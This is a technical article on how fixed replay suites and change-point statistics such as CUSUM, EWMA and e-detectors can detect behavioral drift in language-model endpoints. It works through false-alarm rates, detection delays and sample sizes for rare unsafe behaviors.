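# How much drift can a fixed replay suite detect? Change-point statistics for model behavior

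## Fixed replay suites and what counts as drift

A fixed replay suite is an unchanging set of prompts, with a fixed rule for grading the answers, that someone runs on an AI model at regular intervals. Because the prompts and grading stay the same, a lasting change in the graded answers points to a change in the model or in the system that serves it. Programmers have long done something similar in regression testing, where they rerun old tests after each change to a program to see whether anything that used to work has broken. A language model's output is partly random, however, so an unchanged model can pass a test one day and fail it the next. Interpreting a suite's results is therefore a statistical problem, and many of the tools for it come from industrial quality control.

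Users need a way to detect drift because most of them reach a model through an endpoint, an internet address where a provider serves the model under a fixed name, and they cannot inspect the model itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three groups who depend on the model staying the same: developers who want their applications to keep working, researchers who want to reproduce results, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving it.

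Drift means a lasting change in the distribution of a model's responses to the same prompts, whether sudden or gradual. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for the differences between repeated answers under ordinary conditions, which a monitor has to treat as noise.

### The parts of a suite

The operator picks prompts that test the behavior at stake. For software in regulated industries, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small frozen set drawn from core tasks and past failures. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions, including whether a model accepts that its operator may stop it, and had another model phrase each question six ways. Answers to the six wordings of a question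 tend to agree, so Kaplan treats them as one piece of evidence when calculating the margin of error.

The operator has to hold the settings constant along with the prompts. The best known is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Some of the newest endpoints no longer let the customer choose it. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. If the provider changed the temperature on one of these endpoints, the change would show up as drift. Another setting is whether the model reasons before it answers. One model that Kaplan had deliberately altered looked unchanged with reasoning on and plainly different with it off.

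A single answer per prompt reveals little about how much the answers vary, so many suites send each prompt several times. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests per run, several for each prompt, and compares the distribution of answers with the one recorded at the start.

A grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, then scores each response. The grader must also stay fixed, because a stricter grader and a less safe model can produce the same rise in the unsafe rate (the share of responses that the grader marks as unsafe). Grading stored responses again distinguishes the two cases. Kaplan had a model grade the same 600 replies twice, and 98.5% of the labels agreed. Kaplan also argues that a grader's constant biases cancel out, because they affect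 the answers before and after a change equally. This is only partly true for rare behaviors. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers adds about 10 false marks per 1,000 responses, as many as a true unsafe rate of 1% would produce, and random variation in those false marks makes a real change harder to detect.

### Who runs one, and how often

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two typical operators. A company that keeps training its own model wants early warning of side effects. A regulator that has certified a model wants assurance that the public still gets the certified version, but can check only through the endpoint. Customers also run suites. *PRISM* (2026) presents a tool that reruns a business's full test suite daily against its deployed chatbot prompt to catch drift within 24 hours.

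A developer knows the date of each release and can test before and after it. The framework for regulated software, for example, calls for a run whenever the provider, the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Outsiders may learn of a change only from its effects, so they have to test on a regular schedule. Stability Monitor typically runs every few hours. Cost limits how often they can test. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, an attempt to run a benchmark on five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

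### What can change behind an unchanged name

Providers openly change the model behind some names. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and the company tells customers that it will regularly update the model behind the name. Other names are pinned, which means the provider promises to keep the same model behind them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, will stay the same. However, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can all change, and these changes occasionally shift its behavior slightly. Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

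Changes to a model's weights can affect the widest range of behavior. A provider may fine-tune a model, or train it a little further, to block a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training). This can have side effects on unrelated subjects. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the provider places before each conversation, is quicker to change and needs no training. Modified system prompts led to three incidents with xAI's Grok on X in 2025. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. Chauvin and colleagues think some providers may quietly quantize models to save money, or switch to lighter models when traffic peaks.

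The serving software can change while the weights stay the same. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster by optimizing this software, without changing the weights. Customers would have needed a replay suite to check whether the answers had stayed the same. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an error in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both model names, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

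Routing determines which server handles a request, and hardware is what that server runs on. Faults in either often affect only part of the traffic. During the worst hour of a routing error in August 2025, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected, according to InfoQ (2025). Partial faults are hard to detect with a replay suite because responses from healthy servers dilute the signal. Suppose 16% of requests go to a faulty server where the unsafe rate is 5%, and the rest go to healthy servers where it is 1%. The suite then measures an overall rate of 1.64%, even though some users face a fivefold increase.

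A suite alone can show that the answers changed but not which of these causes changed them, so the operator has to ask the provider. Providers sometimes reply. For example, when Stability Monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

### Changed, changed in a way that matters, or worse

The strictest question about an endpoint is whether anything has changed. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) frame it as a test of whether *P* = *Q*, where *P* and *Q* are the distributions of responses at two times. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test whether the model's parameters have changed. A good detector of such changes doesn't need a meaningful prompt. The 2025 method sends the single letter "x" and examines the probabilities that the model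 assigns to the first token, or word fragment, of its reply. An alarm from such a detector doesn't indicate whether the model has become less safe, since a new server and a removed safeguard can both trigger it.

To test whether a behavior that matters has changed, the operator has to specify the behavior and how much change to tolerate. Richter and colleagues make both choices explicit. A scoring function gives each response a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and the test raises an alarm only when the distance between the old and new score distributions exceeds a tolerance, ε. A company that retrains its own model every week might choose a large ε, while a regulator might set it at or near zero.

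The choice of score decides what the suite can see. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing two versions of a system, the probability that a request leads to a different type of outcome:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here g is the outcome type, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. If both versions answer but one answer is dangerous, D does not register the difference, so *RADE* recommends pairing it with a correctness score. If outcomes are partly random, D also rises above zero when nothing has changed. Averages can hide changes too. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the overall score did not move.

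A replay suite can detect a change in a model's behavior but mislead about whether the model has become worse. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported a steep fall in its ability to tell whether a number is prime, but all 500 numbers in their test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", usually without doing the arithmetic. A test of only composite numbers would therefore have shown an equally steep improvement.

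Their conclusion that the two versions were equally bad may go too far. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time*, a paper on the same comparison, reports that GPT-4 told primes from composites with 84% accuracy in March and 51% in June. Blind guessing on an even mix would score about 50%, so the March figure is well above chance. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of composites, since Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Either way, the original test result reflected a changed habit rather than a lost ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it is very difficult to tell in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

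A suite that counts only unsafe answers would similarly miss a rise in needless refusals, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Drift can also be an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) compared August and October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5, under the same API name, on 14 conversation openings chosen to show whether a chatbot feeds a user's delusions. In August, harmful behaviors outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one; in October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from an earlier benchmark and the sample is small, so differences in procedure could account for some of the reversal. If the reversal is real, it should have triggered a monitor that looks for any change, but not one that looks only for deterioration.

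### What 1,000 responses a day can show

An operator might run a suite of 200 prompts once a day, sampling five responses per prompt for a total of 1,000. If the grader marks an average of 1% as unsafe, the expected count is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day. If the responses are independent and each has the same 1% chance of being marked unsafe, the count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1.

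A day with 14 unsafe responses looks like a 40% increase. It lies only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the binomial distribution gives a 13% chance of 14 or more on any given day. A perfectly stable model will produce such a day about once a week. (Real suites depart from the equal-chance assumption. If two prompts drew an unsafe answer every time and the other 198 never did, the count would be exactly 10 every day.)

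Results on single prompts are even harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database task passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the infrastructure may have silently changed. That is possible, but a single repeat cannot distinguish such a change from chance. *PRISM* counts a test that used to pass and now fails as a drift event. Under an equally strict rule, where a prompt fails if even one of its five answers is unsafe, the example suite would report about nine newly failing prompts every day even if the model never changed.

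In change detection, the baseline is the behavior that the operator records before monitoring starts. It is an estimate. Running the example suite for 30 days gives 30,000 responses, so the standard error of the 1% unsafe rate is about 0.06 percentage points. How long the operator keeps the baseline also matters. If the rate rises gradually from 1% to 2% over 100 days, each day adds only a tenth of an unsafe response to the daily count, which is too little to detect by comparing one day with the next. Measured against the original baseline, the increase reaches 10 unsafe responses a day.

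The change point is the unknown moment at which the distribution changes. An alarm when nothing relevant has changed is a false alarm, and the average run length (ARL) is the mean time until one occurs. Detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. The simplest possible rule, an alarm whenever one day's count reaches a threshold, shows how these quantities pull against each other in the example suite:

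| Alarm when a day's unsafe count reaches | ARL while the rate stays at 1% | Mean delay if the rate rises to 1.4% | Mean delay if the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 20 | 304 days | 13 days | 2 days |

The lower threshold detects the small increase quickly but raises a false alarm every week, so people will probably stop looking at the alarms. The higher one goes most of a year on average without a false alarm but takes nearly two weeks to detect the same increase. An ARL is only a mean, though, and even with the threshold at 20, the chance of a false alarm within the first 30 days is about 9%.

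Power is the probability of detecting a change of a given size within a given number of responses. With the threshold at 20 and a rise to 1.4%, power is 8% for one day's 1,000 responses and 42% for a week's 7,000. A report of "no change" means little unless it states the power. Kaplan illustrates this with a study that finds a misalignment rate of 0.4% before fine-tuning and 0.9% after, and asks whether the increase is real. With 1,000 responses each time, those rates amount to 4 cases before and 9 after, a difference of 5, and the standard deviation of that difference from chance alone is about 3.6. With 10,000 responses each time, the counts are 40 and 90, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

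A suite's usefulness therefore depends on how large a change it can detect, how rare the affected behavior is, how long detection takes, and how often false alarms occur. For a given number of responses per day and a given alarm rule, any three of these determine the fourth.

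## How CUSUM, EWMA and related methods detect a change

The alarm rule is the easiest of these quantities to improve, because a better rule needs no extra responses. An alarm based on one day's count ignores the earlier days, and statisticians have had better rules since the 1950s. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a retrospective on the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, traces the field to Walter Shewhart's quality-control charts of the 1920s and 1930s and to Abraham Wald's sequential analysis of the 1940s, a theory of tests that examine data as they arrive.

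The calculations below use the same example suite and again assume independent responses. The change to detect is a rise in the rate of unsafe responses from 1% to 1.3%, which adds three unsafe responses a day to the usual ten.

### Shewhart charts

A Shewhart chart plots one number for each run and raises an alarm when that number is too far from the baseline, usually by more than three standard deviations. For the example suite, the upper limit is 10 + 3 × 3.15, or 19.4, so the alarm comes at 20 unsafe responses, the higher of the two thresholds tried earlier. The chart's ARL is 304 days, well short of the 741 days a normal distribution would give, because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail.

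If the unsafe-response rate rises to 1.3%, there is a 4.2% chance each day of 20 or more unsafe responses, so the mean detection delay is 24 days.

Much of that delay comes from ignoring earlier counts. Suppose the counts for one week are 14, 15, 13, 16, 14, 15 and 14. None of them comes near the limit, but their total of 101 is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected 70. Bourazas notes in lecture slides on process control that judging each observation alone works well for large, abrupt shifts but wastes the recent history when a shift is small and lasting.

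Pooling the responses by week helps a little. A weekly chart with a three-sigma limit would raise an alarm at 95 unsafe responses out of 7,000. It would give a false alarm only once in nearly eight years and detect the rise to 1.3% in about three weeks. However, a severe change on a Monday would go unreported until the end of the week, and the best pooling period depends on the size of the change, which isn't known in advance.

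The Shewhart chart is optimal in one respect. For a given rate of false alarms, it maximizes the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. Pollak and Krieger proved this, according to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021).

### Deriving CUSUM from pass/fail results

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It treats each graded response as evidence about whether the unsafe rate is still p₀ or has risen to p₁. The likelihood ratio measures this evidence. It is the probability of the response under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀. Taking logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum, so each new response adds its evidence to the total.

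An unsafe response contributes ln(p₁/p₀), and a safe one contributes ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 1.3%, these come to +0.262 and −0.003. For a run of n responses, x of them unsafe, the total is

Z = x ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − x) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

which for the example suite is 0.265 × (x − 11.4). A day with 12 or more unsafe responses therefore counts as evidence for a rise, and a day with 11 or fewer counts against it. Z averages −0.38 while the rate stays at 1%, and +0.42 once it reaches 1.3%.

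If the operator knew the date of the change, adding up Z from that date would be enough. CUSUM instead tries every possible date and keeps the one with the most evidence, which is how *Beyond boundaries* derives it:

W_t = the largest of the sums Z_k + … + Z_t over all starting runs k, or 0 if all of them are negative

Nobody has to store the old results to compute this, because the same number follows from a simple update:

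W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t), with W_0 = 0

The alarm comes at the first run where W_t reaches a threshold h. For example, daily counts of 9, 14, 12 and 8 give W_t values of 0, 0.68, 0.83 and 0.

Without the reset to zero, the sum would fall by 0.38 a day while nothing changed, reaching about −38 after 100 days. After a rise to 1.3% at that point, the sum would take about 92 days to get back to zero.

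Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see in a plot of the raw data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the rise after 60 observations. With a threshold of 1 it would have reacted faster, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112. (This is a single simulated series, so the figure of 60 is not an average.)

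A CUSUM built this way detects only increases in the unsafe rate. To detect a decrease, which might mean the model has begun to refuse harmless requests, the operator runs a second CUSUM with p₁ set below p₀.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page found the method by intuition. Seventeen years later, Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, formulated the detection problem so that it had an optimal answer and proved that Page's method is hard to beat. Lorden's criterion is the mean delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favorable time and follows the least favorable sequence of earlier results. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the sum is at zero. The best rule has the smallest worst-case delay among all rules whose ARL is at least some required value.

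Lorden showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this criterion. As the required ARL grows, the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches 1. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for short ARLs as well as long ones.

Both results assume that the observations are independent, that they follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and that the operator knows both distributions. For the example suite, this means one day's count doesn't influence the next, the baseline rate is exactly 1%, and the rate moves to exactly 1.3% and stays there. Real suites break these assumptions to some degree, and the operator almost never knows the new rate in advance. The results also don't cover a gradual rise. CUSUM can still detect changes in these cases, but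 it isn't guaranteed to do so as fast as possible.

### How long CUSUM takes

After the change, the sum rises by a roughly constant amount per run, so the delay is about the threshold divided by that amount:

delay ≈ h / D

D = n [ p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ]

D is the Kullback-Leibler information per run, which measures how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. It is also the mean of Z after the change. For the example suite, D is 0.415.

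A safe choice for the threshold is h = ln(ARL), where ARL is the shortest average run length the operator will accept. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that this threshold gives at least the required ARL for any sample size. An operator who accepts one false alarm a year sets h = ln 365 = 5.9, and the formula gives a delay of 5.9 / 0.415, or about 14 days.

Shin and colleagues warn that the threshold can be very conservative for CUSUM, and in this example it is. The sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. Allowing for the overshoot, the true ARL at h = 5.9 is about 2,700 days, more than seven years. The comparison with the Shewhart chart therefore understates CUSUM's advantage, since the CUSUM is faster even though it raises far fewer false alarms. Lowering h to 3.8 brings the two charts to about the same false alarm rate:

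| Chart | ARL while the rate stays at 1% | Mean delay if the rate rises to 1.3% | Mean delay if the rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, alarm at 20 | 304 days | 24 days | 2 days |
| CUSUM for 1.3%, h = 5.9 | about 2,700 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| CUSUM for 1.3%, h = 3.8 | about 300 days | 9 days | 2 days |

The charts detect a jump to 2% almost equally fast. The average day then has 20 unsafe responses, so the Shewhart chart raises an alarm on about half of all days, and accumulating evidence can save very little time. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also recommends Shewhart charts for detecting large shifts quickly. An operator can run the Shewhart chart and the CUSUM with h = 5.9 together, and would get a false alarm about every nine months, only slightly more often than with the Shewhart chart alone.

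The formula also shows what a faster alarm would cost. D is proportional to the number of responses, so doubling the suite to 2,000 responses a day halves the delay. It is roughly proportional to the square of the increase. Detecting a rise to 1.15%, half as large, would take about 54 days with h = 5.9 and a chart tuned to that rate. Fewer false alarms are cheap by comparison: adding 1 to h multiplies the ARL by about 2.7 and adds only 2.4 days to the delay for a rise to 1.3%. (For very rare behaviors, a day may bring no unsafe responses at all, and the number of responses becomes the main obstacle.)

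Once the ARL is long, no other rule can detect a change much faster. Xie and colleagues report a theorem by Lai that the smallest achievable delay approaches ln(ARL) / D as the ARL grows. This formula is only approximate at an ARL of a few hundred runs, so the CUSUM with h = 3.8 can take 9 days even though ln 300 / 0.415 is nearly 14.

### EWMA

S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, in 1959. It tracks a smoothed version of the results:

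z_t = λ x_t + (1 − λ) z_{t−1}

Here x_t is the latest count, z_0 is the baseline mean, and the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Each older result gets 1 − λ times the weight of the one after it. With λ = 0.2, the last three runs carry about half the total weight.

If the counts are independent with variance σ², the variance of the average is

Var(z_t) = σ² × λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)]

The chart raises an alarm when z_t is more than L standard deviations from the baseline, where L is often 3. The last factor matters only in the first runs. Montana State University's course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* recommend keeping it for those runs because the tighter limits greatly improve detection of a process that is already off target when monitoring starts.

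The weight λ controls how much history the chart uses. At λ = 1 it is a Shewhart chart. Smaller values average over more runs, which reduces noise and makes small lasting changes easier to detect, but the average responds more slowly to large changes. In the example suite, λ = 0.2 reduces the standard deviation from 3.15 to 1.05 and the three-sigma limit from 19.4 to 13.1. After a rise to 1.3%, the average approaches 13, just below the limit, and random variation typically pushes it above the limit within two weeks.

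Notes from Montana State University compare EWMA and CUSUM on 16 made-up measurements with a target of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest is 2.6, so a three-sigma Shewhart chart would not raise an alarm. An EWMA with λ = 0.25 and a CUSUM both raise one at the sixteenth measurement, after four high values in a row. The notes call the methods roughly equivalent at detecting shifts, which is plausible when the operator has tuned both for a similar shift.

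People can read the EWMA directly, because z_t estimates the current unsafe count. It also needs no assumption about the new rate, but it has no reset. If a lucky week has pulled the average down to 8 when the model changes, the average first has to climb back to 10, whereas a CUSUM in the same position would start from zero.

Successive EWMA values also use much of the same data. Rules of thumb for Shewhart charts, such as raising an alarm after a set number of consecutive points on one side of the mean, assume independent points, so they give too many false alarms on an EWMA chart.

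### When the size of the change is unknown

The standard CUSUM needs a value for p₁, and the choice affects which increases it can reliably detect. In the chart tuned to 1.3%, a day adds to the sum only if it has more than 11.4 unsafe responses, so the sum falls on average at any rate below 1.14%. In a chart tuned to 2%, the threshold is 14.4 responses, or 1.44%. If the rate rises to 1.3%, that chart's sum still tends to fall, and it raises an alarm only if several days happen to have unusually high counts.

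Choosing p₁ therefore also sets a tolerance for small changes. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, sets this tolerance explicitly, as Richter and colleagues do with their ε. With enough data, a monitor can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, but retraining or replacing a model over that difference would waste money. Heinrichs's method smooths the quality measurements and raises an alarm only when they differ from the baseline by more than a chosen Δ plus a margin for random error. It also reports improvements beyond Δ, on the grounds that an unexplained improvement deserves investigation too. The theory assumes that quality changes smoothly, although Heinrichs reports that the method also works for sudden changes.

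An operator who doesn't want to fix p₁ can estimate it from the data with the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) method. For every possible starting date, the method finds the new rate that best fits the later results. It raises an alarm if the best combination of date and rate fits better than the baseline by a wide enough margin. This takes more computation than CUSUM because there is usually no simple update from one run to the next. Xie and colleagues call that a major drawback and describe versions that search only a recent window. For a suite that runs once a day, the drawback is negligible because a year of data has only 365 possible starting dates. A more important drawback is that the GLR method needs a higher threshold than a CUSUM with the right p₁, because searching over many rates makes a good fit by chance more likely.

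A mixture avoids the search by averaging the likelihood ratios for several possible rates. If an operator averages three charts, tuned to 1.3%, 2% and 5%, then in the worst case only one responds, and it has to reach three times the usual likelihood ratio. This raises the log threshold by ln 3, or about 1.1, and adds about 2.6 days to the delay in detecting a rise to 1.3%. The same monitor also responds quickly to the larger changes, so the extra delay seems worthwhile for most operators.

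The Shiryaev-Roberts method deals with the unknown date in a similar way. Where CUSUM keeps the starting date with the most evidence, Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all starting dates:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × exp(Z_t), with R_0 = 0

Shiryaev-Roberts still needs a value for p₁, but it combines easily with a mixture. Because its sum is never smaller than the largest term, it reaches a given threshold at least as early as CUSUM does. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend it when the operator uses the safe threshold, which is 365 on this scale for an ARL of at least 365 days. In the example, its true ARL would be about 640 days, compared with 2,700 for CUSUM, so it leaves much less of the permitted false alarm rate unused.

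Which method is better in theory depends on the definition of delay. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* replaced Lorden's worst case over earlier results with the average delay, given that no false alarm precedes the change. By that standard, Shiryaev-Roberts is closer to optimal than CUSUM has been proven to be, though both are optimal in the limit of long ARLs.

The Page-Hinkley test, common in software for monitoring machine learning systems, is a variant of CUSUM for detecting a change in a mean. It adds up how far each result exceeds the average of all results so far, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when that sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. It needs neither a recorded baseline nor a value for p₁. In a replay suite, however, the changed results also enter the running average, which makes the change look smaller and can hide a slow enough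 drift entirely. Suppose the count averages 10 for 30 days and then 13 for the next 14. By then the running average has risen to almost 11, and the apparent excess has shrunk from three responses a day to about two.

### E-processes and a limit on false alarms for life

Running an ordinary significance test after every run, as many teams would, soon produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so a daily test on an unchanged model would raise one about every 20 days. Retesting the accumulated data after each new result has the same flaw, though it is less obvious. *Who Drifted* (2026) reran a fixed-level test at every step on streams of graded language model outputs. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In the streams that did change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

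An e-process measures evidence of a change and stays valid however often one checks it. It is a nonnegative quantity E_t whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever one decides to stop. One example is the running product of likelihood ratios since the first day, exp(Z_1 + … + Z_t). It is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the unsafe rate has risen. If the rate is still 1%, the gambler can't expect a profit, however they choose when to quit.

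Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms:

P(E_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. If the probability of reaching it were above 5%, the gambler would end with more than $1 on average, which fair odds rule out. The chance of ever raising a false alarm at E_t ≥ 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

A single e-process started on the first day detects later changes poorly, because it loses value while the model stays the same. Shin and colleagues instead start a new e-process every day and combine them into what they call an e-detector. Taking the largest value gives a form of CUSUM, and adding the values gives a form of Shiryaev-Roberts. On an unchanged model, the expected value of an e-detector is at most the expected number of runs so far. If the alarm comes when the e-detector reaches 365, the expected number of runs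 before a false alarm must therefore be at least 365. This proves that h = ln(ARL) is a safe threshold.

The daily restarts replace the lifetime limit with a limit on the ARL, which is a weaker guarantee. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* warns against reading the reciprocal of an ARL as the probability of a false alarm. The time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so with a true ARL of 365 days, an unchanged model has a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm in the first year. For the CUSUM with h = 5.9 and a true ARL of 2,700 days, the chance is 13%. Either monitor is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

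An operator can keep the lifetime limit by giving each new e-process a smaller starting stake, so that the stakes never total more than 1. Shin and colleagues point out that later changes then take longer to detect. Suppose the e-process that starts on day j gets a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)) and the lifetime limit is 5%. By the h / D approximation, a rise to 1.3% would take about 24 days to detect if it came on day 30 and about 36 if it came on day 365. The ordinary CUSUM takes 14 days in either case.

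The choice of guarantee depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer spends an hour reading transcripts, one false alarm every year or two is tolerable, and the shorter delay matters more than the lifetime limit. A regulator who would respond to an alarm by accusing a company of replacing a certified model has more reason to choose the lifetime limit.

E-detectors also work when the operator can't write down a likelihood. Many graders return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail, and the distribution of such scores rarely has a convenient formula. Shin and colleagues show that e-detectors need only the range of the scores and the largest acceptable mean. They demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points margin in every regular-season game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and looked for a change from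 an average of −1 or worse to an average above +1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the method raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. Because they chose a team with a well-known turnaround, the example shows how the method works more than how often it succeeds.

When the size of the change is unknown, a mixture of e-detectors can be used. The mixture is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of components needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between normal behavior and the smallest change of interest.

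*Who Drifted* applies e-processes to a problem specific to language models, a grader that may itself change. A cheap grader scores every response, an expensive one scores a sample, and one e-process combines their results to test for a change in the monitored system. A second e-process tests for a change in the cheap grader, whose current version repeatedly scores a fixed set of answers that people labeled before monitoring began. Because the answers never change, a growing gap between the grader's scores and the human labels can come only from the grader. This second test runs continuously and has its own control of false alarms.

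### Language model monitoring as process control

Yao Xie, who also co-wrote the 2021 survey, argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that keeping a deployed model trustworthy is a problem of statistical process control, like keeping a production line within its limits. Xie wants statisticians to ask whether a system's behavior has changed, as well as whether a single answer is good. Tests before release can't detect such changes, because users, prompts, retrieved documents and the model itself all change afterward.

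The proposed procedure is structured like the charts above. The operator chooses a score that reflects safety, reliability or task performance, estimates how the score behaves under normal conditions, and applies an online rule with a threshold that limits false alarms. Xie lists refusal behavior, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), corrections by human users, and error rates for particular groups of people among the possible scores. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, start an audit, send cases to human reviewers or suspend a feature.

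The article is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how well any of this works on a real service. Xie notes that in live use, each prompt may depend on the previous answer, and users adapt to what the model tells them. The standard assumption of independent observations then fails, and the monitor has to detect a change in how each result depends on earlier ones. Xie also cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for systems of several AI agents that keep learning.

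A fixed replay suite avoids part of this difficulty because its prompts stay the same and no user reacts to the answers. The simple formulas are therefore more likely to be roughly right, but the suite can't detect the changes in users and prompts that Xie wants monitored.

Xie adds that after an alarm, guarantees based on the old behavior may no longer hold, and the operator may have to rebuild them. For the example suite, a new baseline as precise as the first would take another 30 days. The old baseline is worth keeping in the meantime because it describes the behavior the operator originally accepted, and the operator needs it to check whether the provider's fix has worked.

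## How many responses it takes to detect a rare unsafe behavior

In the examples so far, the suite produced about ten unsafe responses a day, but the behaviors that worry people most are far rarer. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in a million responses. At 1,000 responses a day, the example suite would produce one such response about every three years. The public service might produce a thousand a day if it handles a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) says that deployed models process billions of queries daily, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands.

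### The rule of three

If the unsafe rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance that n responses are all safe is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If none of n responses is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above that bound, the chance of seeing no unsafe responses would be less than 5%. With no unsafe responses, the bound is 0.3% after one day of 1,000 responses and 0.01% after a 30-day baseline of 30,000.

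*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version. It splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower bound, which raises the 95% upper bound to about 3.7/n. With no unsafe responses, the lower bound is zero however large n is.

By the same equation, it takes about 3/p responses to see at least one failure with 95% probability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates 299 responses for a rate of 1 in 100 and 29,956 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The example suite would need 30 days to collect the larger number. If each request in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, were sent to the model once, the test would miss a 1-in-10,000 behavior about 95% of the time.

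Seeing one failure takes far fewer responses than showing that the failure rate has changed. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 responses from each version of the model to have 80% power to tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, power is only 23%. The same calculation for rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 gives about 370,000 responses per version.

### How long a rise takes to detect

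A CUSUM can spread this work over many days. Its delay is roughly the threshold h divided by the information per run, as the previous section showed. For rare behaviors the information formula becomes simpler. Let r be the factor of increase, so that the new rate p₁ is r × p₀. The unsafe responses then contribute r p₀ ln r to the information, and the safe ones contribute about p₀ − r p₀. Together:

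information per response ≈ p₀ (r ln r − r + 1)

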